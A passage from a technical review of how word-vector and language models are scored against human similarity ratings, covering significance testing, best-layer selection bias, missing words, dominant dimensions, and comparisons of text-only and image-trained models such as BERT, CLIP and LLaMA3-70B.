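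The two invented models for five verb pairs, described under "Scoring a model by hand", illustrate the error. One has cosines between 0.40 and 0.75 and the other between 0.90 and 0.96, but they order the pairs identically, so both score 0.50. An independent-samples t-test on their cosines still gives t = 5.3 (p < 0.001).

Some of the paper's significance marks are just as odd. On WordSim-353, Shahmohammadi and colleagues mark a difference between 78.9 and 78.8 (rank agreement times 100) as significant at the 0.01 level, but the Williams test would give a t of about 0.2 even if the two models correlated at 0.99. On a benchmark of rare words, they do not mark a rise from 45.5 to 53.2 as significant, although the test would give a t of about 4 if the models correlated at only 0.5 and covered all 2,034 pairs. The mistake does not overturn their main comparison, because the gain on SimLex-999,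 from 40.8 to 52.6, is large enough to pass the correct test at any plausible correlation between the models.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Bommasani and colleagues reported each model's best-scoring layer, as did Linhardt and colleagues for all 32 language models in their study. The highest of many noisy scores is, on average, higher than the true score of any of them.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses comparisons between two neural networks in which researchers search every combination of layers for the highest similarity. If there is no real similarity, the expected maximum over M comparisons can still exceed the average by up to an amount proportional to √(log M), so deeper networks look more alike simply because they have more layers to search. The same argument applies when a model is compared with human ratings,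 where M is the number of layers in the model.

Suppose that a model has 25 layers, each with a true rank agreement of 0.45, and that the chance errors of any two layers correlate at 0.9. By a rough calculation, its best layer will score about 0.48 on the 222 verb pairs of SimLex-999, 0.47 on the full 999 pairs and 0.46 on SimVerb-3500. On the verb pairs, the model therefore beats an equally good single-layer model by about 0.03 only because it has more layers. The bias in Linhardt and colleagues' figures is smaller, about two percentage points at most, because accuracy on 2,555 triplets varies less by chance.

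Gröger and colleagues correct for the search by including it in the test. Applied to a word benchmark, their method works as follows:

1. Shuffle the human ratings among the pairs, which destroys any real relation to the model.
2. Score every layer against the shuffled ratings and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the value that the highest score exceeds in only 5% of the shuffles.
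4. Set the model's score to zero if it falls below that value, and otherwise rescale it so that 1 remains the maximum.

Earlier work had reported that the representations of larger networks converge. Correcting for depth and vector length largely removed this trend for measures based on all distances, but not for measures based on which items are near neighbours. The correction, which compares a model's score with scores from shuffled data, has a narrower use for word benchmarks. It tests a model against no relation at all, not against a rival model, so a score of 0.45 on SimLex-999 would pass easily. To compare two models, it is better to choose each model's layer on one set of pairs and score it on another. A bootstrap allows this, because the researcher can choose the layer on the pairs in each draw and score it on the roughly 37% left out.

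### Missing words

Coverage, the share of a benchmark's pairs for which a model has vectors for both words, changes the test itself. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2015), in *Combining Language and Vision with a Multimodal Skip-gram Model*, had direct visual information for both words in only 42% of MEN pairs and 29% of SimLex-999 pairs. They reported scores for these subsets beside those for the full lists:

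| Vectors | MEN, all pairs | MEN, 42% | SimLex-999, all pairs | SimLex-999, 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (skip-gram) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Images only | – | 0.62 | – | 0.54 |
| Text and image vectors merged after training | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Text and images learned together (version B) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

On SimLex-999, learning from text and images together beats learning from text alone by 0.24 on the covered pairs, where the model has images for both words, and by 0.07 on all pairs. The first figure measures how much images help when they are available, and the second how much the vocabulary as a whole has improved. Testing only on covered pairs can also hide a difference between models. On MEN, the two ways of combining text and images differ by only 0.02 on the covered pairs but by 0.13 on the full list, because merging works badly for words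 without pictures.

The covered pairs are not a random sample either. Lazaridou and colleagues used images only for words that count as concrete, occur at least 500 times in their text, and have an entry in ImageNet, an image collection organised by nouns. A score on those pairs is weak evidence about verbs or abstract words. The subset also has only about 290 SimLex-999 pairs. At that size, two models that correlate at 0.8 must differ by about 0.06 to be told apart, so the 0.54 for images alone and the 0.53 for version B are indistinguishable.

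Language models have a different coverage problem, because their tokenizers cut text into pieces from a fixed list, and a word that is not on the list has no single input vector. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) scores only pairs whose words are both on the list shared by the model families Pythia and OLMo. For the comparison with GloVe, an older set of text-only vectors, it uses the 983 SimLex-999 pairs that all of them cover. A fair comparison must at least score every model on the same pairs. But the shared pairs leave out the rare words on which the models may differ most, so papers should also report the score on the full set of pairs, with a stated rule for missing words.

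### Frequency and dominant dimensions

How the pull of word frequency on the cosine affects a comparison depends on the human ratings. If people's ratings have nothing to do with frequency, the effect is noise that lowers the model's score. If people also happen to rate pairs of similar frequency as more alike, the model gains credit for something other than meaning. A partial correlation removes that credit:

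ρ without frequency = (ρₘₕ − ρₘf ρₕf) / √[(1 − ρₘf²)(1 − ρₕf²)]

Suppose that model A's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.52 and model B's at 0.49. Suppose also that the closeness of two words in frequency correlates at 0.30 with the human ratings, 0.40 with model A's scores and 0.10 with model B's (these three figures are invented). Controlling for frequency closeness with a partial correlation lowers model A's result to 0.46 and model B's only to 0.48, which reverses the order of the two models.

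The cosine has a more serious weakness in models like BERT. It sums one term per vector position, aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and a few positions can outweigh the rest. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding a third entry of 30 to both raises the cosine to 900/905, or 0.994.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found real cases almost as extreme. They computed the cosines of 500,000 random pairs of words or word pieces from Wikipedia in four models with 768 dimensions. In one layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single dimension supplied more than 99% of it. A large but constant dimension would barely affect a ranking, since it raises every cosine alike. So they also checked whether the ordering depended on the dominant dimensions. After they removed one dimension from the last layer of XLNet,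 the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. The figure was 5% for the next-to-last layer of BERT and 99.8% for word2vec.

These dimensions have little to do with word meaning. They respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, and setting them to zero barely changes the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predict. Timkey and van Schijndel then standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Average rank agreement on RG-65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 rose in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. The final layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, now did as well as the middle ones or better.

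A comparison that uses raw cosines can therefore rank two models by how badly a few dimensions distort them. Standardising both models is the simplest safeguard, but it adds another choice of method. Timkey and van Schijndel also tried subtracting only the average, removing the strongest directions, and comparing the ranks of the entries within each vector. The four methods gave different results, and the results of removing directions depended heavily on how many they removed. Trying all four and reporting only the best creates the same problem as reporting only the best layer.

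### The seven problems of 2016

Faruqui and colleagues listed most of these difficulties in 2016 and concluded that word similarity tasks were not a sustainable way to evaluate word vectors. Researchers have since dealt with some of the difficulties.

| Problem | Situation now |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks mix similarity with relatedness | Largely fixed. SimLex-999, SimVerb-3500 and Multi-SimLex ask for similarity alone. Which of the two a model ought to match is still a choice. |
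| Vectors trained for one task get marks for another. A model that labels parts of speech has good reason to place *cat* near *man*. | Open |
| No standard division into pairs for tuning and pairs for testing | Partly fixed. SimVerb-3500 sets aside 500 pairs for tuning, but researchers still choose layers on test data. |
| Scores predict performance on other language tasks poorly | Open. No change to the benchmarks addresses it. |
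| Papers omit significance tests | The tools are free, but researchers use them unevenly and sometimes wrongly. |
| Frequency distorts the cosine | Partly fixed. Newer benchmarks include words from several frequency bands, but the distortion remains. |
| Each word gets one sense. WordSim-353 gives *bank / money* 8.5, as if *bank* never meant the side of a river. | Models now produce a vector for each sentence, but the usual benchmarks still list words without context. |

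Three of these remedies existed when Faruqui and colleagues wrote. Some researchers tuned their vectors on one benchmark and tested on the others, Rastogi and colleagues had published their minimum gaps, and a 2012 benchmark presented each word in a sentence. The average benchmark on their list had only about 781 pairs, too few to split further without making the results unstable. SimVerb-3500 eased that problem for verbs later the same year. Until better methods appeared, Faruqui and colleagues recommended judging vectors on the language task they are meant for, and accepting that different tasks would favour different models. This is sound advice for building a product, but less useful for finding out what a model has learned about verbs, because a good result on a whole task can come from many other abilities.

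### Changing the input to find the source of agreement

Even a significant and fairly measured gap between two models doesn't show which properties of words or sentences produce the agreement. Wu and Khosla (2026) study this in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* by changing one property at a time, but they compare language models with each other, not with people, and use sentences instead of single words.

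The method builds on similarity matrix comparison, in which models A and B each give a distance for every pair of sentences in a set, and the rank correlation between the two lists of distances measures how alike the models are. In the counterfactual version, model A still gets the original sentences, but model B's distances are measured from each original sentence to an altered version of each other sentence. These mixed distances are then correlated with model A's. If the alteration changes nothing that the agreement depends on, the correlation stays the same. The size of any drop shows how much the altered property matters.

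Across 16 models, swapping who does what to whom ("The president advised the doctor" becomes "The doctor advised the president") barely lowered the correlation. Changing the nesting of clauses or the order of two sentences also had little effect. Changing the logic, from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla conclude that much of the agreement on the other sentence types rests on shared words. The contrast may partly reflect vocabulary, because the swaps mostly keep the same words and the change of logic replaces some. Wu and Khosla reply that the drop grows through the middle layers, which suggests that vocabulary doesn't fully explain it.

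A related experiment shows that words alone are not enough. Paraphrasing lowered the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the word order while keeping every word lowered it to 0.22.

Wu and Khosla also found that two models can agree overall but disagree about close neighbours. The correlation between the models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among pairs that were close neighbours in at least one model. Part of this drop is expected, since correlations shrink when the items cover a narrow range. The result still matters for word benchmarks, because a model can get good rank agreement by separating *reply / respond* from *snooze / happen* while ordering the pairs in between almost at random.

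The counterfactual design would also work with human ratings. A researcher could use the SimVerb-3500 ratings in place of model A, and build model B's verb vectors from sentences with scrambled word order or with the nouns around each verb replaced. If rank agreement stayed about the same under scrambling but fell sharply when the nouns changed, the model's agreement with people about verbs would depend mainly on which nouns appear with each verb.

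## Comparisons of finished models

Most studies of rank agreement compute word vectors from models that someone else has trained, then rank the models by score. This costs little and lets researchers study models that few of them could afford to train. It shows how well each model agrees with people, but does much less to explain why one model agrees better than another.

### BERT and five visually trained models

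Pezzelle and colleagues used this design in 2021 to test whether training on images brings BERT's word vectors closer to human judgments. They compared BERT with five models built on it and trained with images, and included GloVe as an older baseline. Four of the five (LXMERT, UNITER, ViLBERT and VisualBERT) take a sentence and an image together, both in training and when tested. The tested versions of these four all started from BERT's weights and then trained on the same collection of captioned web images with the same tasks, such as filling in missing words and deciding whether a caption belongs to an image. The fifth, Vokenization, learned from text in which a program had matched each word to a picture, and it reads only text when tested.

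The researchers averaged over sentences to get one vector per word, as Bommasani and colleagues had done. They used 113,708 sentences, each paired with an image. Some describe everyday photographs, and others come from short stories that people made up about a series of photographs. The sentences include both words of 91% of the benchmark pairs, a much higher coverage than in earlier work with images. The average word occurs 171 times, but 61 of the 2,278 words occur only once, so each of their vectors comes from a single sentence.

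The scores below are rank agreement for each model's best layer, so they are all somewhat too high.

| Model | Input when tested | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none (fixed vectors) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| BERT | text | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| LXMERT | text and image | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| UNITER | text and image | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
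| ViLBERT | text and image | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| VisualBERT | text and image | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Vokenization | text | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

All five visually trained models beat BERT on MEN, although LXMERT's lead is only 0.005. Vokenization's lead of 0.07 is too large to be chance, since the Williams test gives a t of about 10 if Vokenization's cosines correlate with BERT's at 0.8.

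On WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and the verbs of SimVerb-3500, no visually trained model matches BERT. Pezzelle and colleagues conclude that visual information seems to harm how models represent more abstract pairs. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that visual information helps, because the best visually trained model trails BERT by 0.03 or less on each benchmark, and none of the three gaps is significant at a correlation of 0.8. Only the weaker models, such as LXMERT on SimLex-999, are clearly behind.

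The sentences used for averaging also affect the scores. When the researchers built BERT's vectors from about 127,000 Wikipedia sentences instead, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.73 on WordSim-353 and fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on MEN. Captions work better for concrete words but slightly worse than encyclopedia text for other words.

### Concrete pairs

MEN is the most concrete of the five benchmarks, but its builders also chose its words from image labels, so either property could explain the advantage on MEN. Pezzelle and colleagues therefore scored the models again using only pairs in which both words have a concreteness rating of at least 4 out of 5.

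On the remaining 396 SimLex-999 pairs, LXMERT scores 0.57, ViLBERT 0.55, Vokenization 0.51 and BERT 0.49. LXMERT was the worst of the BERT-based models on the full list but is the best on these pairs, so its losses come from pairs with at least one less concrete word. If LXMERT and BERT correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8, LXMERT's lead gives a t between 2.2 and 3.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

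The result for WordSim-353 is less convincing. LXMERT leads BERT by 0.66 to 0.61 on 121 concrete pairs, too few for a gap of that size to be significant, and the other four visually trained models score below BERT, some only slightly. The researchers stress that at least one visually trained model beats BERT on the concrete part of every benchmark, but this is a weak test because any of the five models could be the one that does so. All five beat BERT on the concrete MEN pairs. BERT's score there, 0.7368, is identical to its score on the full list, which is either a coincidence or a copying error.

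Individual word pairs give some idea of how images and captions change a word's vector. The researchers sorted the pairs in each benchmark into five equal groups by human rating and again by cosine similarity, then counted how often a model put a pair in the same group as people did. Random guessing would match 20% of the time. BERT matched on 38% of SimLex-999 pairs and 41% of MEN pairs, and Vokenization on 35% and 45%.

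People rate *creator* and *maker* as near-synonyms. BERT put the pair in the top similarity group, Vokenization in the middle one and ViLBERT in the second lowest. In the captioned sentences, *creator* usually refers to a person and *maker* to a machine, so pictures would make the representations of the two words less similar. Vokenization agreed with people on *bakery* and *zebra*, putting the pair in the lowest group. BERT put it in the middle group, probably because several captions describe cakes with zebra decorations.

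### Where in the model the agreement peaks

BERT's agreement with human similarity judgments is highest in its first few layers and then declines. Vokenization's agreement rises through almost all of its layers and drops only in the last two. UNITER, which processes words and image regions together from the start, peaks late on the two most concrete benchmarks, RG-65 and MEN, but very early on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. LXMERT first processes the sentence and the image separately, and its agreement barely changes across the layers that combine them.

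Earlier work suggested that UNITER combines language and vision gradually, while LXMERT does so at once. The curves of these two models fit that account, under which agreement on concrete words would improve as more visual information enters. The other two models fit it less well. VisualBERT is built like UNITER, but its agreement peaks in a late layer on MEN and in the first layer on RG-65.

These curves all come from raw cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dominant dimensions distort cosines in BERT's late layers, so the measure may explain some of BERT's decline, as well as the differences between the models' curves.

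### CLIP and GPT-2

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one for captions and one for images. Its contrastive training raises the cosine similarity between a caption and its own image and lowers it between that caption and other images. The caption network has nearly the same design as GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word, so the two make a natural comparison. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, gave both models single words with no surrounding sentence and scored every layer.

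| Model and input | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, word alone | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2, word between markers for the start and end of a text | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, word between the same kind of markers | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

CLIP leads on every benchmark, with about half of GPT-2's parameters. The gap comes partly from the test. A single word is an unusual input for GPT-2, and just adding the markers raised its RG-65 score from 0.09 to 0.44. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged GPT-2's vectors over 100,000 sentences, it scored 0.31 on SimVerb-3500, slightly above CLIP, but CLIP still led on the other three benchmarks.

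The dominant dimensions also affect the comparison. In GPT-2's last layer, the five largest entries make up more than 97% of a word vector's length, and the average cosine between two words in context exceeds 0.95. In CLIP, the five largest entries make up 39%, and the average cosine stays below 0.25 in every layer. Comparing raw cosines therefore puts GPT-2 at a disadvantage. Wolfe and Caliskan did not correct for this, but they report that in nearly every case CLIP still outscores published GPT-2 results that include such a correction.

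The comparison does not show whether images or contrastive training helped CLIP, because GPT-2 had neither. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge this and suggest comparing CLIP with models trained contrastively on text alone. *Robin, a Type of Cat* (Chen, 2025) made such a comparison for a different relation, that of a kind to its category, such as *robin* to *bird*. Seven text-only models with contrastive training generally did better than five CLIP-type models, which had an advantage only in distinguishing this relation from the one between two members of the same category. The result does not directly apply to similarity ratings, but it suggests that contrastive training accounts for a good part of CLIP's lead over GPT-2.

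### Recent language models and triplets

Linhardt and colleagues scored 32 newer text models on the Three Terms Task. The models came from six families and had between 270 million and 9 billion parameters. Seventeen had only basic training, and 15 had also gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The test used the 2,539 triplets that remained after excluding those with a tied human vote.

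The best layers of many models came close to the average person's 0.82 agreement with the majority, and a few reached it. Among the models with only basic training, OpenELM-450M, one of the smallest, scored highest, at 0.82. Instruction tuning raised the four Qwen-2.5 models from about 0.66 to about 0.79 and one Minitron model from 0.59 to 0.78, but it hardly changed the Llama and OpenELM models. For comparison, vectors that record how strongly people experience each word through each sense and part of the body scored 0.74.

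A model that scores 0.82 predicts the majority vote about as well as a typical rater does. Higher scores are possible, for the same reason that a model can exceed the agreement between single raters on SimLex-999. The figure for people is slightly inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

As with the Qwen-2.5 models, the Llama models' written answers improved sharply with size. The models with one, three and eight billion parameters matched the human majority on 48%, 69% and 82% of triplets, while their vectors stayed between 80% and 82%. Gemma2-9B's answers did slightly better (83%) than its vectors (82%). The OpenELM models, whose vectors were among the best, never produced a usable answer. The vectors also poorly reflected how much people disagreed. The correlation between the margin of the human vote and how clearly the vectors favoured one option stayed below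 0.4 for every model.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared models using only their written answers. They asked each of 77 models with publicly downloadable weights 35,000 triplet questions about 128 objects such as *lion*, *banjo* and *car*. They fitted vectors to each model's answers, rotated and scaled these to match vectors fitted to human answers, and measured how much of the variation in the human vectors they explained. Instruction-tuned models did clearly better (t = 5.11). Neither training on images as well as text nor the number of parameters made much difference.

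The weak effect of size seems to contradict Linhardt and colleagues, probably because Studdiford and colleagues put many properties into one statistical model. One of these, the width of the internal layers, was among the strongest predictors. Width grows with size, so it may account for much of the effect of size. Other differences may also explain part of the finding about images, because the image-trained models in such a collection differ from the others in many ways at once.

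### How the word reaches the model

The highest SimLex-999 score from vectors in these studies comes from LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model Meta released in 2024. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* gives the model a few dozen definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new definition without its word. It takes the vector from the point where the model is about to supply the missing word. Using a definition instead of the word itself avoids ambiguity, because a definition of *bat* fits either the animal or the piece of sports equipment, but not both.

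With 72 worked examples, the larger model reached a rank agreement of 0.776 on SimLex-999. FastText, an older set of text-only vectors, scored 0.464, and a set with a separate vector for each sense of a word scored 0.513. The comparison somewhat favours the larger model because it was given definitions, which tend to be similar for near-synonyms, and the older vectors did not use them.

The same vectors did less well on the odd-one-out judgments, which people had made from pictures of objects. LLaMA3-70B chose the same object as people in 52.4% of triplets, against 43.5% for FastText. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the researchers estimate a ceiling of about 67.7%, based on how often people agree with each other. LLaMA3-70B's score is therefore a little over halfway from guessing to the ceiling. It matched people least often on triplets where they had relied mainly on colour or texture.

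Wording also matters for text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector, mainly for search. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven of them on single words, first alone and then with spaces or a short phrase added, such as "meaning:" or "Represent the semantic concept:". The best scores were 0.692 on SimLex-999, 0.811 on WordSim-353 and 0.855 on MEN.

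Adding a phrase to each word changed the ranking of the models. On bare words, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small came fifth of seven on SimLex-999 with 0.502. With its best phrase it scored 0.671 and came second. Voyage AI's voyage-3 rose from −0.071, which is no agreement, to 0.587. No phrase suited every model. "Represent the semantic concept:" raised text-embedding-3-large from 0.723 to 0.811 on WordSim-353 but lowered all-mpnet-base-v2, a smaller open model, from 0.744 to 0.651. Ranjan reports the best of eight input formats for each model on each benchmark, chosen on the test pairs themselves, so the top scores are biased upward, as they are when a model's best layer is chosen that way.

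The ratings a chat model gives also depend on how it is asked for them. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) compares ratings from current models with human ratings of 659 word pairs, using ordinary correlation. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.885 for similarity and 0.815 for relatedness, and DeepSeek-V4 reached 0.879 and 0.837. When DeepSeek-V4 had to give its scores before its reasons instead of after them, its correlation for similarity fell to 0.828, a larger difference than the one between the two models.

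### When the agreement appears

Some developers publish copies of a model saved throughout training, so researchers can track how agreement with human judgments develops. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* uses 153 copies of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. It examines the fixed vector each word has before the first layer and measures agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's rho.

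In Pythia, agreement with SimLex-999 came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of 142,000 training steps, and the broader set of measures of meaning and grammar levelled off or peaked at about 15% of training. OLMo behaved very similarly. By the end of training, Pythia's fixed vectors scored 0.56 on the WordSim-353 pairs that test similarity and 0.21 on those that test relatedness, compared with 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe. Although Pythia is the larger model, its vectors were no better than GloVe's at similarity, and they reflected association much less.

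The vectors continued to change long after their agreement with human judgments had levelled off. Words of similar frequency rank moved closer together, which is the frequency effect that distorts cosines. The pairs that moved closer together the most were rare technical nouns and their plurals. SimLex-999 consists mostly of common words, so its score cannot measure this kind of learning.

### Matched models from 2026

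Several studies from 2026 try to isolate the effect of images by comparing a language model with an image-and-text model from the same family, but their results conflict. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 Vision using text-only prompts. The vision models' ratings of word concreteness agreed more closely with human ratings, and the improvement was larger for more concrete words.

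*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares Qwen3 with Qwen3-VL in a study of how people and models understand abstract concepts. In its rating experiment, the text-only Qwen3 agreed better with people at both sizes, scoring 0.703 against 0.517 with eight billion parameters and 0.507 against 0.457 with four billion. The paper calls the comparison only suggestive, because the paired models may also differ in training data, objectives and later tuning.

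The two results would be compatible if images helped with concrete words but not abstract ones, as in the 2021 comparison with BERT. This is only one possible reading, because the results come from different model families and tasks, and neither uses a list of word pairs. Comparisons with brain activity are also mixed. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) notes that models with visual training can do better when people process single concept words, while comparisons based on people's reports of sensory experience can favour text-only models.

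*Aligned Machine* (2026) tests embedding models against people's comparative judgments. It finds only moderate agreement overall and a consistent gap between text-only and multimodal models. The type of task affected agreement more than the choice of model within either group.

### What a gap between finished models can mean

The SimLex-999 scores in these studies show how many things change from one model to the next.

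| Model | Training material | How researchers obtained the vector | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | text | one fixed vector per word | 0.39 |
| CLIP | captions and images | word between two markers, best layer | 0.48 |
| Vokenization | text with matched pictures | average over captions, best layer | 0.49 |
| BERT | text | average over captions, best layer | 0.52 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | undisclosed | word after a short phrase, best of eight formats | 0.69 |
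| LLaMA3-70B | text | definition after 72 worked examples | 0.78 |

LLaMA3-70B differs from BERT in size, amount of training text, training objective and the way researchers obtained its vectors, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributes to the 0.26 gap between them. Changing the input alone can have as large an effect. A short phrase in the input raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score from 0.29 to 0.57, a change nine times as large as the gap between Vokenization and BERT.

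The 2021 study came closest to a fair test, since four of its visually trained models started from BERT and shared their training data. But those four models had also trained on a large collection of captions that BERT had not. Captions are mostly about visible things, so the extra text alone could improve the vectors of concrete words. The study did not include a copy of BERT trained further on the same captions without the images, which would have separated the effect of the text from that of the images. The four models also received an image with each test sentence and BERT did not, so their vectors reflect both their training and the test images. Vokenization receives no images during testing, but its training text also differs from BERT's, and it may have trained on some of the images that accompany the test sentences.

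Comparisons of finished models can still refute the claim that a model needs images to reach a given score, because a single text-only model that reaches it is enough. On SimLex-999, the text-only LLaMA3-70B scores 0.78, well above any visually trained model in the 2021 comparison. Its shortfall on the picture-based triplets is weaker evidence that images are needed there, because a larger text-only model, or a better way of obtaining the vectors, might close it.

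## Experiments that add images to training

The visually trained models built from BERT differed from it in training text as well as images, so comparing their scores with BERT's doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Researchers can isolate it by training two models on the same text and giving images to only one. In practice, something else usually changes too, such as the type of network or the amount of text, so the strength of each result depends on how well the experiment controls for these differences.

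### Four ways to add images

The simplest method joins two existing vectors for each word. For *owl*, researchers average a vision network's outputs over many pictures of owls and append this image vector to the word's text vector. If the image and text vectors each have length 1, the cosine of two joined vectors is the average of their text cosine and their image cosine, so a pair with a text cosine of 0.3 and an image cosine of 0.7 gets 0.5. Joining works only for words with pictures, which is why joined vectors did well on the part of MEN whose words had pictures and badly on the full list.

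Lazaridou and colleagues designed their own method to get around this. They trained skip-gram vectors on 800 million words of Wikipedia and, for 5,100 words with pictures, added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = Σ max(0, 0.5 − cos(u, v) + cos(u, v′))

Here u is the word's vector, v is the average vector of 100 pictures of what the word names, and v′ is the picture vector of another, random word. Suppose the vector for *owl* has a cosine of 0.6 with its own picture vector and 0.3 with that of *donut*. The penalty is 0.2, so training moves the *owl* vector towards the owl pictures and away from the donut pictures. Once the first cosine exceeds the second by 0.5, the penalty is zero and only the text affects the word's vector. Version A compares the word and picture vectors directly. Version B first multiplies the word vector by a matrix that the model also learns, so the word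 and picture vectors needn't match entry by entry. Only about 5% of the words in the running text have pictures, but the vectors of other words move too, because those words occur near the same words in the text as the words with pictures.

Shahmohammadi and colleagues start with already trained text vectors and learn one linear map, a matrix M that turns a text vector t into a grounded vector g = tM. To learn M, they feed the grounded vectors of a caption, one word at a time, into an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory of the sentence. The LSTM is trained to output the vector of the image that the caption describes. Training changes M and the LSTM but not the text or image vectors. It uses 118,000 photographs with five captions each, and only the 10,000 most frequent caption words. Afterwards the researchers discard the LSTM and apply M to two million words, including words such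 as *justice* that no photograph shows.

The last method is the CLIP objective, which matches captions to images. For a group of n captioned images, let s(i, k) be the similarity between caption i and image k, multiplied by a scale that the model learns. The loss for caption i is

−log [ e^s(i, i) / (e^s(i, 1) + … + e^s(i, n)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right image. With 512 pairs in a group, a model that can't tell the images apart gives the right one a probability of 1/512. A mirrored term uses the probability of the right caption for each image. This objective doesn't reward predicting the next word, so the model learns whatever helps to tell one image from another.

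### Pulling words towards their pictures

Lazaridou and colleagues trained their text-only vectors on the same text and with the same settings as their vectors that used images, so theirs is one of the better-controlled comparisons. Besides MEN and SimLex-999, they used a benchmark in which people had rated the same 7,500 word pairs twice, once for similarity of meaning and once for how alike the things look. Adding images with version A of their model raised rank agreement with these ratings from 0.62 to 0.72 for meaning and from 0.48 to 0.63 for looks.

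Adding images also shifted the nearest neighbours from words for things found together to words for things of the same kind, which SimLex-999 rates as more similar. The text-only neighbours of *donut* were *fridge*, *diner* and *candy*, and with images they were *pizza*, *sushi* and *sandwich*. For *owl*, *eagle* and *falcon* replaced *squirrel*. *Cigarette* replaced *coffee* as the closest neighbour of *tobacco*, even though *tobacco* had no pictures in training.

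Some of the gain may come from people's labels rather than the pictures. The vision network had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, so its image vectors placed owls near eagles partly because of how people classify birds. Shahmohammadi and colleagues also used a network trained on labelled photographs. A clean test of vision would require a network trained without labels.

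### Does the linear map need images?

The map improved GloVe vectors a great deal and fastText vectors much less. The scores are rank agreement times 100.

| Benchmark | GloVe | GloVe with map | fastText | fastText with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 80.5 | 85.1 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| SimLex-999 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| WordSim-353 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| MTurk-771 (relatedness) | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.1 | 74.5 |
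| Rare words | 45.5 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| Average, including SimVerb-3500 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 |

fastText's 2.5-point gain on SimLex-999 is borderline significant. The Williams test gives t = 2.0 if the old and new vectors correlate at 0.9, and t = 1.4 if they correlate at 0.8.

Shahmohammadi and colleagues suggest that fastText gains less because it also uses the parts of words, such as *eat* and *ing* in *eating*. Another explanation is that GloVe had a fault that any reasonable linear map would have repaired. A linear map can shrink dominant directions like the ones that distort cosines in BERT and XLNet. If GloVe has such directions, shrinking them would improve the ranking with or without images.

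Adjusting GloVe's vectors after training can improve their similarity scores without images. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) proposes removing the few directions along which word vectors vary most. In *An Empirical Study on Post-processing Methods for Word Embeddings* (2019), this step raised GloVe's average over eight similarity benchmarks from 54.8 to 61.6 but barely changed skip-gram's (64.7 before, 64.2 after). Two other image-free methods in the same study lowered GloVe's average.

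*Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings* (2018) describes a method even closer to the map. It multiplies the vectors by a matrix with one adjustable number, α, which controls how much to boost or shrink the dominant directions. FastText began nearly 10 points ahead of GloVe on SimLex-999 and 3.5 ahead on MEN. With the best α for each set of vectors, the gap fell below 0.1 on both. Since α = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, the best α can't have lowered fastText's score, so GloVe must have gained at least as much as the gap shrank. That is nearly 10 points on SimLex-999 and about 3.5 on MEN without images, compared with 11.8 and 4.6 for the map trained on images. Choosing α on the benchmark itself slightly inflates GloVe's gains.

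Shahmohammadi and colleagues report no control map that would settle the matter, because all their variants use images. They compare their vectors with those of an earlier system that could also learn by producing a second caption for the same photograph, which needs no image vector, but they list only the versions of it that used images as well. A suitable control would be easy to run. One could shuffle the images among the captions before training, or train the LSTM to predict the vector of another caption.

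Their variants' scores depended heavily on the network that reads the caption. With the same photographs, mapping each word straight to its image gave an average of 25.3, far below plain GloVe. Averaging the words of the caption gave 55.9, a simpler relative of the LSTM gave 60.1, and the LSTM gave 63.6. The researchers compared these designs on the benchmarks themselves, so the best figure is again somewhat too high.

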